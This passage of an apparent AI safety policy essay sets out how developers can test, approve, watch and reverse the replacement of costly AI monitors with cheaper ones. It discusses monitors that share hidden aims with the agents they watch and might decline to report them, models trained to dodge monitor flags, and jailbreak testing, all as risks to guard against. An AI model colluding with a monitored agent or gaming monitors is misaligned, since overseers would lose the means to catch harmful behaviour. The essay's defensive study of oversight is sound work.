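None of these claims compares one check with another. If a cheap monitor can't detect subversive reasoning, the last claim is false, however badly the old monitor did. METR suggests in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* that measurements of monitor performance could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind. A finding of non-inferiority can't help with that, because it only describes the new monitor's performance relative to the old one's.

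Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misaligned models (those with aims their developers didn't intend) has eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others are that various kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated. Before replacing a monitor, a developer with an argument like this can trace which claims depend on it. If the argument would hold with no monitor, even a large loss of detection may be acceptable.

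An absolute case needs numbers that nobody has. The estimate of 7 successful attacks a year depends on the number of attempts, the strength of the other safeguards and the detection rate on real attacks. AISI says that showing artificial attacks represent real ones is a difficult, unsolved problem. In a paired comparison, some errors in these numbers affect both checks and partly cancel, although earlier sections gave several reasons why they may not. A qualitative safety case is also insensitive to small changes. A developer that has argued catastrophic harm is "unlikely" can probably make the same argument after the detection rate falls by 5 percentage points, and again after it falls by 10.

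A developer needs both an absolute safety case and a relative test against the costly check. The absolute case sets the minimum standard for any check and provides the estimates of harm needed to set a sensible margin. The relative test catches losses too small to change the wording of the safety case. If the developer can't make the absolute case for the costly check either, it should put the saving towards a better monitor.

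### Whether testing delays useful checks

Developers could reply that both demands put too much weight on a single monitor, which at companies such as OpenAI is only one of several layers. If the other layers stop 90% of what a monitor misses, a 5-point drop in its catch rate adds one successful attack for every 200 attempts. A long trial can also do harm by delaying a better check. In the earlier example, a costly check that read a fifth of the traffic caught 19% of harmful transcripts, while a cheap one that read everything caught 80%. If a trial delayed the cheap check by six months and there were 500 attempts in that time, monitoring would miss about 305 more of them than it would have with the cheap check in place.

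This is a good argument for turning on the cheap check quickly, but not for turning off the costly one. The developer can run the cheap check on all the unread traffic today, alongside the costly one, so the trial delays only the savings from turning the costly check off. The argument is stronger when the developer can't afford both checks, or when reviewers can't handle the alarms from both.

Speed matters most after someone finds a new way around a safeguard. In its 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic expected to fix many such weaknesses within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. Requiring months of testing before each adjustment would leave a known weakness unfixed during that time. But running an adjusted classifier on a few thousand stored transcripts takes hours, so the developer can do that before deploying it and run any slower tests afterwards.

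Tests with human attackers are much slower. By the earlier estimate, comparing two systems this way would take roughly 25,000 hours of attacks on each. In an earlier study that Anthropic cites, 405 invited attackers put in just over 3,000 hours. Money may be less of an obstacle than time. Anthropic's bounty paid up to $26,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many questions. At that price, rewards for the 26 vulnerabilities needed for each system would cost at most $676,000 per system. That could be a small part of the saving for a company whose monitoring adds a fifth to its computing bill, but spending that much would make no sense for a check that looks for spam.

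### Who should verify the comparison

The developer runs the test, chooses the margin and keeps the savings, so someone else should check the result. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. They could do this for a claim like "The cheap check's detection rate is at most 3 percentage points lower than the costly one's on each of these five kinds of attack", but "The new monitor performs comparably" is too vague to falsify.

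monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six claims about monitoring, two of which, coverage and capability, correspond to quantities that a comparison can measure. Another of their claims is that the monitors are trusted. They point out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that a monitor with the same hidden aims as the agent it watches might choose not to report that agent. A test on labelled transcripts can't rule this out, because such a monitor could do well on the test and still not report the agent when it mattered.

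Either the cheap check or the costly one could be more trustworthy. A small classifier is too simple to have plans, although a probe still depends on activations from a model that may be untrustworthy. A prompted copy of the newest model can recognise more kinds of harm but is harder to trust. If the replacement is more closely related to the monitored agent than the old check was, an evaluator should count that as a loss even when the detection rates are equal.

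Unlike readers of a published paper, an embedded evaluator can find out whether the developer declared the margin before seeing any results, whether the costly check had a fair prompt and threshold, and whether the check in use is the one the developer tested. The evaluator can also hold back some attacks of its own, so that nobody trains the cheap check on them.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents, run continuously, and produce detailed public reports at least quarterly, with clear ways to escalate concerns. Current practice falls short of this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. They will study whether models try to subvert their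 developers, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Four months may be long enough to check a comparison before a replacement, but not to monitor the year after it. Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### A standard graded by stakes and similarity

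The standard in the table combines the rules and arguments above and is not itself an existing rule. It requires more evidence when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse, and when the cheap check is less like the costly one. Each cell in the right-hand column adds to the requirements in the cell to its left.

| The cheap check is... | Harm is limited and reversible | Harm is severe or irreversible |
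|---|---|---|
| A compressed copy of the costly check | Few changed verdicts on harmful transcripts of each kind; false alarm rate within its margin | New attacks aimed at the copy; an outside evaluator confirms the result |
| A smaller model that does the same job | A paired non-inferiority test on each kind of harm, with a weakened check that must fail | Separate teams attack each check; a safety case for the whole system |
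| A different kind of check, such as a probe in place of a prompted model | The same paired test, including unfamiliar kinds of attack; both checks run side by side for a trial period | The costly check stays on, in a cascade or on a large sample, until live attack trials and outside approval support removing it |

The more similar a replacement is to the original check, the more a test on known attacks reveals about unknown ones. A compressed copy is trained on the same data as the original and reads the same text, so an attack that fools only one of them will usually be a borderline case. A probe and a prompted model have much less in common. They can give the same result on every attack in the test set and still differ widely on later attacks, as happened with the two classifiers that Majhi and colleagues tested on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

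Reversibility covers both whether people can undo the harm and whether the developer can undo the switch to the cheaper check. If an agent deletes files, the company can restore them from a backup, but nobody can take back instructions for growing a pathogen. The developer can return the costly check to full use fairly quickly if it is still installed and running on a sample, but effectively can't if the check's processors now train another model and nobody has updated its prompt in a year.

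The same developer might treat two replacements differently. Suppose the first is a version of its scam monitor that stores numbers at lower precision and costs half as much. The developer runs both versions on a few hundred harmful transcripts of each kind, finds that almost no verdicts change, confirms that the volume of alarms is steady, and switches that week. The second is a probe that would replace a prompted model that detects biological weapons misuse. The margin for this replacement might be 0.1 points, which is far too small for any feasible test to confirm, so the developer would keep the prompted model and use the probe to extend coverage.

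These requirements apply only to replacements. A developer who adds a check, or patches one against an attack already in circulation, can test the change afterwards, provided that all other checks stay on.

The most doubtful part of the standard is the bottom right of the table, which could keep an expensive monitor running for years because nobody can collect enough evidence to remove it. Erring toward keeping the monitor seems right for a harm that could kill thousands of people. The requirement would become unreasonable if the developer classed every kind of misuse as severe, or if keeping the old monitor used up money that could fund a better one.

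### How small losses add up

Even a strict test before each replacement allows detection to decline slowly. Suppose a developer replaces its monitor five times, each time with a cheaper one whose detection rate is 2 percentage points lower than the last one's. If the test allows a drop of up to 3 points, every replacement passes, but the detection rate falls by 10 points in total.

| Check | Detection rate | Change from the previous check | Change from the original |
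|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | | |
| First replacement | 88% | −2 | −2 |
| Second | 86% | −2 | −4 |
| Third | 84% | −2 | −6 |
| Fourth | 82% | −2 | −8 |
| Fifth | 80% | −2 | −10 |

The monitor now misses twice as many attacks as the original, although every test result was correct. Medical statisticians call this biocreep, and it can happen when each new drug has to be non-inferior only to the latest one on the market.

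Larger tests don't prevent this. Suppose the margin is 3 points and successive checks disagree on 10% of harmful transcripts. A check that is 2 points worse than the one before it has an 80% chance of passing a test on about 6,200 harmful transcripts, and it would pass a still larger test almost every time. Passing it is correct at that margin, so the mistake is in the choice of comparator.

The remedy is to compare every replacement with the original. The second replacement in the table is 4 points worse than the original, which exceeds the 3-point margin, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the decline would normally stop at 88%. The developer could instead divide the margin among five replacements, allowing each one 0.6 points, but a margin a fifth as wide needs 25 times as many transcripts, or about 17,000 instead of 687 when there is no true loss.

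Comparing a replacement with the original is easier for monitors than for drugs. A developer can store the original model, prompt and threshold, and run them on new transcripts years later. If the original depends on another company's model, that company may withdraw it, so the developer should prefer a version it can keep. Anthropic's commitment on classifiers rightly refers to the *initial* system. The nuclear rule is weaker here because it measures each change against the plant's updated safety report, which already includes the earlier changes.

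The original check can also become a poor benchmark if new attacks lower its detection rate. Setting a minimum detection rate, taken from the safety case, prevents a replacement from passing just because the original has declined. If the original falls below that minimum, the developer needs a new benchmark, which should be a better check rather than simply the one currently in use.

Many replacements are made as routine updates. Anthropic said in a 2024 plan, still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), that it would regularly update its classifiers with data from new attacks and organise its monitoring as a flowchart so that it could easily add models and steps. Frequent updates help against people who keep finding new attacks, but each edit to a prompt, threshold or training set can make the check slightly worse at detecting old attacks while making it better at detecting new ones. Testing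 every edit separately would be excessive, so a developer can let small edits accumulate and test the current version against the original each quarter, or sooner after a large change.

Losses can also build up across layers. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, so that 0.1% get past all three. If the developer replaces each layer with one that misses 13%, the share that gets through rises to 0.22%. A team responsible for one layer would see only its own loss, so someone has to track the loss across the whole system.

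### Watching the cheap check in use

After the switch, the obvious precaution is to keep running the costly check on a random sample of traffic. If the cheap check costs 1 unit per transcript and the costly one costs 100, running the costly check on 1% of transcripts brings the average cost to 2 units per transcript, which still saves 98%.

For rare harms, though, a random sample reveals very little. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The cheap check misses 12 of these, and the costly check would have caught six of the 12. A 1% sample will include one such conversation about every 17 days. If the costly check has a 1% false alarm rate, it will also raise about 100 false alarms a day on the sample, so people will have to read about 1,700 flagged conversations to find each real miss. If the number of such misses doubled, three months of sampling would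 have only about a 64% chance of detecting the increase, using a test that wrongly reports an increase 5% of the time when there is none.

Sampling works much better for common problems. If one coding session in 100 contains a minor breach of the rules, the same 1% sample will turn up about six missed cases a day, and a change will show within a few weeks.

For rare harms, the developer also has to plant attacks. For example, a team could send 50 known harmful requests a day through the live system from test accounts and record both checks' verdicts. The reviewers shouldn't know which alarms are tests, so that the exercise also measures whether anyone responds. OpenAI supplements its simulated attacks with red-teaming and audits of current traffic.

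The planted attacks have to change over time. Apollo Research says in an overview of its monitoring research that it wants labelled examples from sources that developers can easily refresh, so that the examples keep up with changes in the agents. If the same 50 attacks ran every day, the engineers would eventually tune the cheap check to catch them, and its score would stop being informative.

### Tests that allow constant checking

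A developer who looks at these results every day needs a sequential test, which accounts for the repeated looks. A simple version keeps a running score that compares how well two explanations fit the discordant cases.

Suppose that when the developer approved the switch, the checks disagreed on 10% of harmful transcripts and the costly check was the one that caught 60% of those. The loss was then 2 points. If the loss grew to 5 points and the checks still disagreed on 10%, the costly check's share of the discordant cases would rise to 75%. The score starts at 1, and each new discordant case changes it:

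- If only the costly check caught the attack, multiply the score by 0.75/0.60 = 1.25.
- If only the cheap check caught it, multiply the score by 0.25/0.40 = 0.625.

The developer raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20. When the costly check's true share is 60% or less, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone looks at it. When the true share is 75%, the score takes roughly 60 discordant cases to reach 20, which means about 600 planted attacks, or 12 days at 50 a day.

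This shouldn't be the only test, because a developer could keep the score below 20 by planting very few attacks. A second score that inverts the two fractions solves this. It is multiplied by 0.8 when only the costly check caught the attack and by 1.6 when only the cheap one did. If it reaches 20, that is evidence that the loss is still *below* 5 points. If the true loss is 2 points, this takes about 55 discordant cases, or 11 days. The developer can restart the second score every quarter and let the approval lapse if the score doesn't reach 20 in time.

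Both scores depend only on how the discordant cases split, so the developer must also track how many there are. If the checks began to disagree on 20% of attacks and the split stayed at 60 to 40, the loss would double to 4 points, but neither score would reflect the increase. The tests also need separate scores for each kind of harm, for the same reason the original comparison did.

### Events that cancel the finding

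Some changes make the earlier evidence irrelevant at once, and the developer shouldn't wait for a score to drift. In its advice on when to repeat tests of AI models, AISI lists major model updates, new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a particular field, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and relevant advances by outsiders. Most of these could also change how well a monitor works. For monitors, the list should include:

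- an update to the monitored model, which matters most for a probe, since it may fail on the new version's activations
- a change to the costly check, if later comparisons depend on it
- any training that rewards the monitored model for avoiding flags from the cheap check
- publication of a new way to get past the cheap check
- a serious incident that the earlier tests did not anticipate

The last of these has already happened with a different safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. OpenAI would have learned little about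 harm that only appears over a long sequence by comparing two monitors that judged single actions.

When an event cancels the finding, the developer may not have to switch back to the costly check immediately. If the cheap check is a probe and the monitored model has had a minor update, the developer can rerun the stored transcripts through the new version, retrain the probe if necessary and repeat the paired test before release. If the test isn't finished by then, the developer should use the costly check until it is.

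### Switching back

Before replacing the costly check, the developer should write down the conditions for returning to it, while nobody yet depends on the saving. Reasonable conditions are that the first running score reaches 20, detection of planted attacks falls below the absolute floor, or the cheap check's coverage drops below the level the developer promised. The plan should name the person who decides whether to switch back, and an embedded evaluator should see the results at the same time as that person.

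A single missed attack is harder to interpret, because a cheaper check that is well within its margin will still miss some attacks that the costly one would have caught. In the main example, it missed 60 out of every 1,000. One missed scam is therefore no reason to switch back to the costly check. But for biological weapons, where the developer may have planned for one extra successful attack in a century, one confirmed miss is strong evidence that the plan was wrong.

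Switching back to the costly check also needs computing capacity. If the check runs on 1% of traffic, running it on everything takes 100 times as much capacity, which the developer may not have. The plan could put the costly check on the riskiest accounts first, limit what the monitored model may do, or suspend some uses until there is enough capacity.

The developer also has to find out what the cheap check missed while it was failing. If it kept the transcripts, it can run the costly check on everything since the last satisfactory result, again starting with the riskiest accounts. At a million conversations a day, a problem that took 12 days to detect leaves 12 million conversations to recheck. A developer that deletes transcripts after a week would already have lost about 5 million of them. Before the switch, the developer therefore has to decide how long to keep transcripts and how to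 protect users' privacy while it holds them.

If the cheap check fails, the developer can test an improved version later. The developer will probably have trained that version on the attacks the old one missed, so it will do well on those. It has to pass a test that uses other attacks and compares it with the original costly check, at the original margin.
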